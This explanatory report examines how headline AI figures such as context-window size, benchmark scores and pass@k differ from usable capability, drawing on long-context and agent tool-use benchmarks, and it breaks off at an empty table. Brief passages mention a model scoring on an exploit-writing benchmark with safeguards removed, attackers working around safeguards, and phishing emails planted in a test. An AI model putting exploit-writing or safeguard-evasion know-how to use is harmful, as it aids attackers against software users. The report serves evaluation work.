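# Advertised and usable AI capabilities: how forecasters, evaluators and regulators should read headline numbers

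## What headline numbers state and what users can rely on

A language model may accept a million tokens of text in one request and still fail to use much of it. (A token is a unit of text that the model processes, often a word or part of one, and a million tokens is several books' worth.) Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that several of the models accept a million tokens. It also states that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

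Anthropic's million is a headline number, a figure that a company uses to announce a capability. Other headline numbers include a test score, the length of task a system can finish unaided, and the amount of computation used to train it. Buyers, forecasters and governments mostly want to know the system's effective capability, which is what it does dependably on a stated kind of task, at a stated success rate, cost and level of human help. The capability gap is the difference between the headline and the effective capability. It is usually a shortfall, though a system can also do more than its headline suggests. A gap does not imply that anyone lied. Anthropic's million, for example, is an accurate figure for how much text the models accept.

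### The basic terms

The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts in one request. As well as the user's document, Anthropic counts the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of any tools, and the model's own reply, including the reasoning it writes before answering. Because the reply counts, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000. The other 128,000 are the longest permitted output. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that a provider can also set the limit lower than the model's own.

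Effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated task, so one model has many effective lengths. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight hidden items in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, so Astra can use nearly its whole window for that task. Other tasks are harder, and *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) found that added length reduces performance most when the evidence is broad or scattered.

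A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest definition, from Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation*, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. It searches, runs code or clicks, then uses the result to choose its next step. The harness is the software that makes this possible by supplying tools, memory, instructions and retries. Anthropic illustrates how much a harness can contribute with a Pokémon game, which earlier Claude models needed a complex harness to play and Claude Fable 5 finished from screenshots alone. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineers stress that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A common headline number for agents is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled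 human takes.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers and lawmakers count training computation in FLOP and write the totals as powers of ten because the full numbers have more than twenty digits. A FLOP count does not directly measure what the trained model can do.

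### Four conditions that a headline leaves out

In a hypothetical case, a vendor announces that its agent settles 90% of insurance claims correctly. The vendor tested the agent on typed, complete claims without human help, spent $4 on computation for each claim, and reported the average. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a week reads the announcement.

How much the insurer can rely on the agent depends on the claims, the tolerance for error, the budget and the help from staff, even when the underlying model stays the same. Only 600 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims are typed like the vendor's, and the agent gets 540 of them right. The other 400 are photographs of handwritten forms, and it gets 200 of those right, for an overall score of 74%. If the insurer wants to pay claims without a second look and can tolerate one mistake in a hundred, it can hand over only the 100 weekly claims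 for broken windscreens, because the agent is not that dependable on any others. If the budget is 40 cents a claim, it doesn't cover checking answers against the policy, and the score on typed claims drops from 90% to 78%. If a clerk types out the illegible words at the original budget, the score on the photographs rises from 50% to 85%, and the weekly total of correct claims rises from 740 to 880.

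Effective capability depends on the distribution of tasks, the required success rate, the budget, and the human help allowed. The question "can it do claims?" can't be answered until all four are specified.

Real tests show the same dependence. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests models on long engineering jobs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average score, at about $105 an attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads between about 33 cents and $50 an attempt, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, leads below 33 cents. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 reaches a coverage score of 0.90 for 9 cents an episode, while the company's Fable reaches 0.99 for $1.56. Whether the extra nine points are worth about seventeen times the price depends on the accuracy the job requires. Long prompts also cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists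 twice the normal input rate for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, so a fresh prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18 before any output, against $2.70 for one of 270,000.

The success rate needs particular care because a model's output varies from run to run and people mean different things by "it works". The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test three candidate fixes and keep a good one. Its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%, which is the relevant figure for a customer-service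 desk that must get three callers in a row right.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, observes that most widely used benchmarks allow no human help. In many real deployments, people supervise and steer the model, so benchmark scores can understate what a person and a model can do together. They can also hide how much checking the person has to do.

### How a gap arises

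Some headline numbers present a limit as though it were typical performance. Context windows are one example, and a chip's advertised peak speed is another, since real training runs reach only part of it. People who build products tend to learn this quickly and stay far below the limit. The pipeline in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), which uses agents to map what software hospitals have adopted, cuts every web page to 20,000 characters before an agent reads it because output gets worse as input grows.

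A company can also report its best run, which readers then take for a typical one. OpenAI's announcement of Astra says that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting with five levels, and a customer who leaves it low to save money should not expect the published score. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, the same announcement gives Astra a score of 88.0% with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four tries. Both figures are informative and OpenAI labels both, but neither gives the chance of succeeding on all four attempts. If attempts on a given task are independent, that chance is between about 60% (if every task is equally hard) and 88% (if each task is either always or never solved), which is a wide range for anyone who needs consistent results.

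A clean test can be a poor stand-in for messy work. Anthropic's engineers advise that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed a task, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader will check. This is good advice, but it makes the test more clearly specified than most office work, where much of the job may be finding out what the client wants. The underlying question is what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In robotics, Stanford HAI reports a best success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and a success rate of 12% on real household tasks. The tasks also differ, so messier surroundings cannot explain the whole drop, but the 89.4% is not a sound basis for buying a robot.

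Sometimes a headline number is unreliable because the test is flawed. Its questions or answers may have leaked into the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or its answer key may be wrong. Such faults led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known coding benchmark. Even when contamination is suspected, its effect is hard to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws before, so it built a second set of tasks from flaws found between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The 61-point gap could reflect contamination, but the new tasks may also be harder, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

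Finally, the version a developer tests may differ from the one it sells. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, and cautions that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. The difference is large for ExploitBench, because OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards it adds for customers. At launch, the customer version refused to write any proof-of-concept exploits, so ordinary subscribers had almost none of the tested capability. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb a public leaderboard, and said it may also have trained on test data; Meta disputed this, according to Stanford HAI.

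All of these push the headline number above what a user gets, but the number can also be too low, often because of a poor harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments run by the ARC Prize Foundation. As the programmer Simon Willison reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, at $19,000. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Faulty tests can also lower scores. When a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic's engineers consider the task more likely to be broken than too hard. A system may also manage longer jobs than its context window suggests, since software can summarise earlier work and continue past the limit. A low score shows that a model failed with a particular harness, prompt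 and budget. Another team that tries harder may get a better result, which is why researchers run elicitation experiments.

### Who uses the numbers

Forecasters extend trends, so a steady gap between headline numbers and effective capability does little harm to their predictions. If a headline number doubles every six months and effective capability is always half of it, every predicted date moves back by six months and the growth rate stays the same. Forecasts go wrong when the ratio changes. Stanford HAI reports that context windows have grown almost thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, while the input length at which leading models reach 80% accuracy on two long-text benchmarks grew about 250-fold in nine months. A forecaster who applied a fixed discount to window sizes would have missed the faster trend, which was the one that mattered to users.

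Evaluators, who test models for developers, customers or governments, need to record test conditions more than they need to discount headline numbers. Their comparisons are valid only if the harness, effort, number of attempts and level of help are the same for each model, or if the evaluators report the differences.

Regulators have to write rules before they know how a system will behave. Some laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Other rules, including companies' own safety policies, use a capability threshold, a described ability that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. Marking a score down, as a buyer might, can be exactly the wrong adjustment here, because an attacker can try again until something works, may have money,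 and may find a way around the safeguards. The 99.2% chance of at least one success in four attempts is therefore closer to the figure a regulator needs than the 88.0% chance of success in one. A hospital that buys the same model should care about the chance that all four attempts succeed, so no single discount can serve both.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Controlled tests change one factor, such as input length, and keep the rest constant. This makes them the best way to find out what causes a failure, but their tasks are artificial. Repeated runs measure how consistent a system is, which a single average hides, but a model can be consistent on a test that doesn't matter. Audits re-examine the questions, answer keys and training data. They can show that a score is untrustworthy, but often cannot provide a correct one.

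Records of real work show which tasks people hand over to agents and how closely they supervise them. But people presumably delegate the tasks they expect to go well, so a high success rate may reflect the users' judgment as much as the model's ability. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI avoid this problem and directly measure how much AI helps. However, they are slow, and the model is often out of date by the time the results appear.

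Elicitation experiments can prove that a system is capable of at least a certain level of performance, but a failure never proves that it can do no more. Case histories compare an old claim with what later happened, which no laboratory test can do. Their weakness is selection, because writers remember spectacular failures and surprises and rarely write about launches whose numbers turned out about right.

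## Controlled tests of long inputs

Researchers measure effective context length by taking a task that a model does well on a short input, adding text without changing the question, and noting the length at which accuracy falls below a chosen standard. The added text must not make the task itself harder, but in many tests it does. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, which sells search infrastructure for AI applications, gives the example of Graphwalks, in which a model explores a network of links from a random starting point. A longer Graphwalks input means a larger network, so a falling score could reflect the length, the harder problem or both.

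Token counts also vary between models, because each model splits text differently, as *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns, and people using a chat window may not notice when a document exceeds the model's limit. Because of this variation in token counts, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measures its test inputs in characters, from 10,000 to a million.

### From one hidden fact to thirteen tasks

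The simplest design hides one sentence (the "needle") in a long stretch of unrelated text (the "haystack") and asks for the fact it contains. Researchers can generate any number of cases and check the answers automatically. Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that accuracy drops when the relevant information is in the middle of a long input, a finding that Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Context Compaction Theory*. *Needle Threading* (2024) accounts for this by defining a model's effective length as the length it can handle wherever the needle is. For most of the models it tested, this was far below the advertised limit. Chroma, however, tried 11 positions in its own needle test and found no notable difference.

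Models soon scored close to 100% on the basic test, which made it useless for comparing them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with 13 tasks. Some hide several needles, or surround the right one with decoys. Another scatters a chain of assignments through the text (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on) and asks for every name that shares a value. Others ask for the most frequent words in a long list, or for an answer from one paragraph among many irrelevant ones. In the version of the paper that covers 17 models, the team ran 500 examples of each task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

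RULER sets its threshold at 85.6%, the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. It defines a model's effective length as the longest input length at which the model's average score is above that threshold.

| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 32,000 | Score at 64,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
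| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1 million | 16,000 | 85.4% | 80.9% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% |

Ten of the 17 models met the standard at 32,000 tokens, and only Gemini met it at 128,000. But the effective lengths are sensitive to the choice of standard. GradientAI's model missed the standard at 32,000 tokens by 0.2 points, so a standard of 85% would have doubled its effective length. GPT-4's effective length is 128,000 tokens at a standard of 80% and 32,000 at 90%.

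A standard can also be relative to the model's own performance on short inputs, which changes the ranking. LWM fails RULER's fixed standard at every length because it scores only 82.3% even at 4,000 tokens, but its score declines slowly as inputs get longer. If the standard were 85% of its own starting score, its effective length would be 16,000 tokens, the same as GradientAI's model under the fixed standard. The fixed standard is more useful to a buyer who needs a certain accuracy, and the relative one to someone studying how length affects a model.

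### Questions that share no words with the answer

In the basic needle test, the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, the hidden sentence is about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, a model must have learned that the museum is in Helsinki and must make that connection while it searches.

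NoLiMa tested 13 models and defined a model's effective length as the longest input at which it kept at least 85% of its short-input score. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 scored less than half of their short-input scores, and GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on NoLiMa. The two tests use different standards for effective length, but most of this 32-fold gap comes from the difference in task.

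Chroma objects that NoLiMa measures two abilities at once, because 72.4% of its questions require outside knowledge. That describes the test fairly, but it doesn't explain why scores fell on longer inputs, since the models needed the same knowledge on short inputs and did well.

Small models still show the pattern. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that, at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scores 77.0% on a question-answering task but 17.2% on NoLiMa.

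### Whether length alone does harm

Chroma ran the broadest of these experiments, with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It kept the question and needle fixed and varied only the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as inputs grew, and fell faster when the question was less similar to the needle. Chroma also planted distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these effects were larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, which is worse for a user who doesn't check.

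In a more realistic test, Chroma asked 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, including those that reasoned before answering. However, the short version had already been narrowed to the relevant parts, so the difference combines the difficulty of finding the evidence with any effect of length itself.

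Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find information in a long input from its ability to use it. They took ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted essays between them. Separately, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

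To test whether the essays were distracting the models, the team replaced them with blank spaces. The two small open models they tested still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 spaces. The team then masked the filler, blocking the models from attending to it but keeping the facts and the question as far apart as before. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on a simple task (adding three numbers from a list of 50) fell from 97% to 47%. Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on general knowledge and 7 points on school mathematics, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics.

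Yinuo Liu's *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the conclusion. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and filled the rest of the input with either neutral text or similar sentences about other codes. On a small Qwen model, accuracy with neutral text stayed between 96% and 100% at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Masking the neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. Liu argues that masking is a poor substitute for harmless text because it creates a long gap between positions, which the model did not encounter in training.

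The criticism of masking is convincing, but Liu's own headline result is less so. Many of the competing sentences gave a different code for the same river (about 50 on average in the longest inputs), and nothing in the text marked which code was right, so a careful human reader would have failed too. The models scored 97% or better in contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction. Chroma's distractors are stronger evidence that competing content harms performance, because a careful reader could rule out each one.

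Liu's experiment also concerns looking up a fact, while Du and colleagues mostly tested problem solving. Liu found that a small model's score on general-knowledge questions fell only 1.6 points with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 23 points with the same length of blank space. This suggests that a long run of spaces is itself an unusual input, and that the whitespace results overstate the effect of ordinary text. It doesn't undermine the essay results. Small models do seem to reason worse after 30,000 tokens of unrelated prose, even when they can recite the problem, while neutral padding has fairly little effect on plain lookup.

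### How long inputs cause errors

Part of the explanation is competition for attention. When a model processes a token, it scores the other tokens it can see for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, Liu writes the evidence's share as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)).

Suppose N other tokens all score lower than the evidence by the same margin m. The evidence's share of the attention is then 1 / (1 + N·e^(−m)), which is half when m equals the natural logarithm of N. That is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. The required margin grows slowly with N, which fits the finding that neutral filler does little damage to lookup. Near-copies of the evidence do more damage because their margin is close to zero. One near-copy cuts the evidence's share to about half, and nine cut it to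 about a tenth, however short the input is.

Liu measured the share of attention that went to the evidence in five small models. The logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly a model did, while the logarithm of input length explained 2% to 8%. In one model, performance barely changed until the share fell to about 0.35, then deteriorated quickly. These results are correlational, since Liu did not alter attention to see whether performance changed.

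A second cause is that training data contain far more short documents than long ones, so models rarely have to relate tokens hundreds of thousands of positions apart during training. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add that the usual ways of encoding position become worse at distinguishing distant positions. Hsieh and colleagues saw performance drop abruptly when they gave models inputs longer than any in their training. Training on longer inputs helped overall, but not always. A model trained at a million tokens did worse on inputs of 256,000 tokens than a related model trained at 512,000.

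*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* adjusts the position encoding to suit the question. This raises Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. At the longer length, the model keeps 52% of its 4,000-token score instead of 47%. The method mostly improves reading at both lengths and does little to slow the decline, which suggests that position is not the whole problem.

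Errors compound in tasks that need several facts. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time, independently, it finds all eight of a set only 66% of the time. In practice, the errors are less regular than this. When Hsieh and colleagues asked the model Yi-34B for eight items instead of one, its score dropped by about 15 points, and when several values belonged to the same label, it often repeated some and left out others. On the word-counting task, it copied over 80% of its output from the worked example in its instructions when the input was 128,000 tokens long, but did not do this on short inputs.

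### Newer models and the "50 to 65%" rule

Many of these results come from old or small models. GPT-6 Astra, a current model, retrieves eight hidden items almost perfectly at up to a million tokens, which is far beyond anything in RULER's table. Tests with several items are harder than the original needle test. Chroma describes one, MRCR, in which a long conversation contains many similar requests and the model must retrieve a particular one, such as the third. This requires precise tracking among decoys, so high scores at a million tokens are real progress on competition for attention. However, these scores measure only retrieval. Du and colleagues found that small models could retrieve a problem perfectly and still fail to solve it, and a retrieval test cannot detect that failure in a large model.

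The usable share of an advertised window varies too widely across models and tests to support the rule of thumb that it is 50% to 65%. In RULER's table, effective length ranges from under 0.4% of the claimed window, for LWM, to 50%, for four models. Even the 50% is partly an artefact of the test lengths. Each was double the one before, so a model that passed at 64,000 tokens and failed at 128,000 could have started failing anywhere in between. Llama 3.1 70B is one of those four models, and its usable share on NoLiMa is under 2%. Astra's usable share for finding hidden items is close to 100%. The rule would also imply that Llama 4 has at least five million usable tokens, purely because Meta claimed ten million.

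### Doing without a long window

Engineers reasonably reply that a model rarely needs to see everything at once. *You don't need long context* tests this idea on two recent models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. When a long job's conversation reaches a limit, such as 12,000 tokens, the harness has the model summarize its progress, then starts a fresh conversation with only the task and the summary. Engineers call this compaction. For long documents, the harness stores the text in files and lets the model search them with ordinary command-line tools.

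Compaction had little effect on accuracy. Across six benchmarks of long jobs and several limits, Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. Even when the harness compacted after every action, Opus solved 70.2% of the tasks on a software benchmark, against 70.0% with its full history. On the same hardware, a configuration with a 256,000-token window costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token as one with a 16,000-token window, depending on the model.

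On seven benchmarks with long documents, searching the files did about as well as reading everything or much better, with changes from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT. The largest gains should be discounted somewhat, because the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a shorter input. Some inputs ran to a million tokens, and Opus 4.5's window is 200,000, so it could not have read those in full. The searching model also had tools that the reading model lacked, and a one-line program counts words more reliably than any model does by reading. These differences don't matter to a customer who just wants the answer.

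The more serious limit is that a summary loses information, and the harness writes it before anyone knows what the next question will be. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. Its answers to those questions were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size (a standard data structure that records membership compactly, with occasional false positives) did far better, so the space was sufficient but poorly used.

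*You don't need long context* anticipates the objection with the example of an agent that tosses coins and must later recall one particular toss. It proposes storing the full record and letting the agent look things up. This works when a question indicates what to look for. Summarising the whole record afresh for each question is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that, for a coding session of 800,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5, it would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing.

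For many jobs, then, the size of the context window matters less than the quality of the search. In the document benchmarks, the amount of text Opus worked through stayed roughly constant as the documents got longer, so the answers depended on only a small part of them. A reader judging whether a 900-page contract is consistent can't rely on a small part of it. Qin and colleagues found that added length hurts most when evidence is broad or scattered, as it is here, and neither a summary nor a keyword search is an obvious solution for such tasks.

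### What synthetic tests miss

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a planted sentence has nothing to do with the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and that the evidence it provides is limited to that sentence. In real documents, the relevant clause often resembles its neighbours, and its meaning may depend on a definition 200 pages earlier. These differences suggest that synthetic scores overstate how well models handle real documents. Other differences suggest the opposite, since real files have headings, dates and an order, and a superseded draft is usually recognisable as one.

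Researchers also cannot assume that they know which features of the filler matter. All 18 models did better when Chroma planted a sentence in an essay whose sentences it had shuffled than when it planted one in a coherent essay. Chroma had expected the planted sentence to stand out more in the coherent essay, and it has no explanation for the result.

Hsieh and colleagues concede that they could not check whether RULER's scores predict performance on realistic work, because there were few realistic long tasks that were easy to grade. They recommend using RULER as a quick check on behaviour, and prefer tests like NoCha, the benchmark in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. For NoCha, people who had read a book wrote pairs of closely matched statements about it. This test is much closer to what a lawyer or an editor wants from a long context window, but somebody has to read each book first, and nobody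 can lengthen a novel while keeping everything else in it the same.

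## Repeated-run tests of tool use

Agents act through tool calls. The harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, and the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. In a simulated online shop, for instance, to return a customer's water bottle, the model names the return tool and fills in the order number, the item number and the payment method to refund.

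A developer who says that a model "supports tools" means that it can write tool requests in the right format. A high function-calling score means that the model also writes the right request for a given instruction. But Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench* that the tests behind such scores supply all the necessary information in the first instruction. To finish a real job, a model must choose the right tool, fill in its arguments, read the result, recover from errors and stop at the right moment.

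Yao and colleagues examined 36 shop tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed through its own fault. In 55% of them, it used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. For example, it picked the wrong lamp from the stock list for a customer who wanted a dimmer one with a mains adapter. In another 25%, it made a wrong decision. In one case, it exchanged the first of a customer's two items straight away, which ruled out exchanging the second because the shop allows only one exchange request per order. In the remaining 19%, it did only part of the job, as when a customer asked for a wrong address to be corrected on all orders and the model stopped after checking one. Checking the format of the calls would have missed most of these mistakes.

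### One success and eight successes

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, as a counterpart to pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass^k and pass@k are the averages of these values over its tasks.

Because of that averaging, agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Here are three agents that each succeed in 90% of single attempts:

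| How the 90% is spread across tasks | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 43% | almost 100% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 58% | almost 100% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^k, the chance of solving a task in all k runs. An agent that solves every task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 80% of the time also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8^8, or about 58%, because repeated runs don't lower its score on the tasks it always solves. For a given average, pass^k is therefore lowest when every task has the same success rate and highest when the agent either always or never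 solves each task.

The agent in the last row is the easiest to use, if someone can work out which tenth of the tasks it fails. A shop could then give those tasks to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The agent in the first row might fail any task, so staff would have to check all its work.

Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, which is easy to confuse with the chance of serving k different customers correctly. If eight customers bring requests drawn at random, each has a 90% chance of a good result with any of the three agents, and the chance that all eight get one is 43%. Differences in success rate between tasks matter when the same request comes back, or when a company can sort requests in advance.

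Researchers have to estimate p from c successes in n runs. Raising c/n to the power k overstates pass^k on average, so Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k). With nine successes in ten runs and k = 3, that is 84 groups out of 120, or 70%, whereas (9/10)^3 gives 73%.

### Simulated customers

In a τ-bench task, the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays a customer whose goal the agent can learn only by talking to them. At the end, a script compares the database with the single correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any facts they needed. The customer's wording changes from run to run, so repeated runs test whether the agent handles the same request consistently.

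GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested. It solved 61% of the 115 shop tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks in a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts, was just under 25%. If its success rate had been the same on every shop task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Researchers have since extended and corrected the test. τ²-bench adds telephone support, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. τ-trait, described in *CAST* (2026), varies the customers' personalities and adds a telehealth service. *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions more than 75 corrections to the original airline and shop tasks, and *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, reports that some unsolvable tasks remain. An agent can't consistently pass a task whose answer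 key is wrong, so old τ-bench scores probably understate what the models could do.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder successor set in a fictional bank. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and the agent can use 51 of the tools only after finding them mentioned there. In one of the 97 tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but under the bank's policy, given the card's history, the agent should cancel it. The best single-attempt result was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2, and no model got above 13.4% on pass^4. When the agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best result rose only to 39.7%, so searching was far from the only difficulty. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each was solvable, so faulty answer keys are less likely to explain the low scores than in the original test. The models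 tested are now several releases old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Although pass^k comes from this family of tests, developers don't always report it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small model, averages τ-bench results over four runs. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of the single-attempt success rate, but it doesn't show how often the model completed the same task in all four runs.

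### How errors compound over steps

Errors compound over the steps of a job as they do over several facts in a long document: if each step succeeds independently with probability s, all n steps succeed with probability s^n. The banking tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average and 33 at most. An agent that gets 99% of calls right would complete 90% of ten-call jobs and 72% of 33-call jobs. At 95% per call, those figures fall to 60% and 18%. (The same arithmetic helps explain why an agent's time horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.)

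This calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the job, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the job falls from 1 − s to (1 − s)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of calls right and repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Its success rate on 33-call jobs is 72%, compared with 18% if it made no repairs.

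Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends a good deal on the tools. In τ-bench's shop, an attempt to exchange an undelivered order returns an error message, and the agent can try something else. If the agent exchanges the wrong lamp, the tool reports success, because the request was valid. The airline's tools likewise don't check the baggage allowance, so an agent that misreads the policy gets no warning. Undetected mistakes also tend to cause errors in later steps. The errors are then no longer independent, and one wrong belief can make the whole task fail.

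### Everyday errands

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary office and household work than customer-service tests, which have tidy databases and one correct outcome. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by topic and used the groups to build 100 tasks. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with a folder of 188 files, including old versions, conflicting records and some phishing emails. They ran 12 models in five harnesses at three effort levels, three times each, leaving out one incompatible model-harness pairing, for 53,100 runs. An AI judge graded most tasks against a checklist, and a run passed only if it met every item.

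OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-attempt success rate, 62.5%. Given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. It therefore failed every attempt on 24.9% of tasks, and both passed and failed the same task under the same conditions on 26.3%. Averaged over all models and harnesses, the single-attempt success rate was 44.4%, and the rate of succeeding all three times was 28.2%.

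Even specialists can mix these figures up. The trade-press report *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) said that Astra had 75% accuracy in one test, which dropped to 49% when the test was "repeated two more times". The 75% already includes all three attempts, and the figure for one attempt is 62.5%, so a reader of the report would overestimate the model's single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points.

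Results on E-Bench, a set of 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music app and a meeting app, show a similar drop. According to the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* ("A counterintuitive truth: agents' success rates in real work are still low"), Tencent and two universities tested 11 models on it. The best model, Kimi K3, averaged 73.8% but got all three attempts right on 58.8% of tasks.

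| Test and result | One attempt | All k attempts | All k attempts, if every task had the same success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
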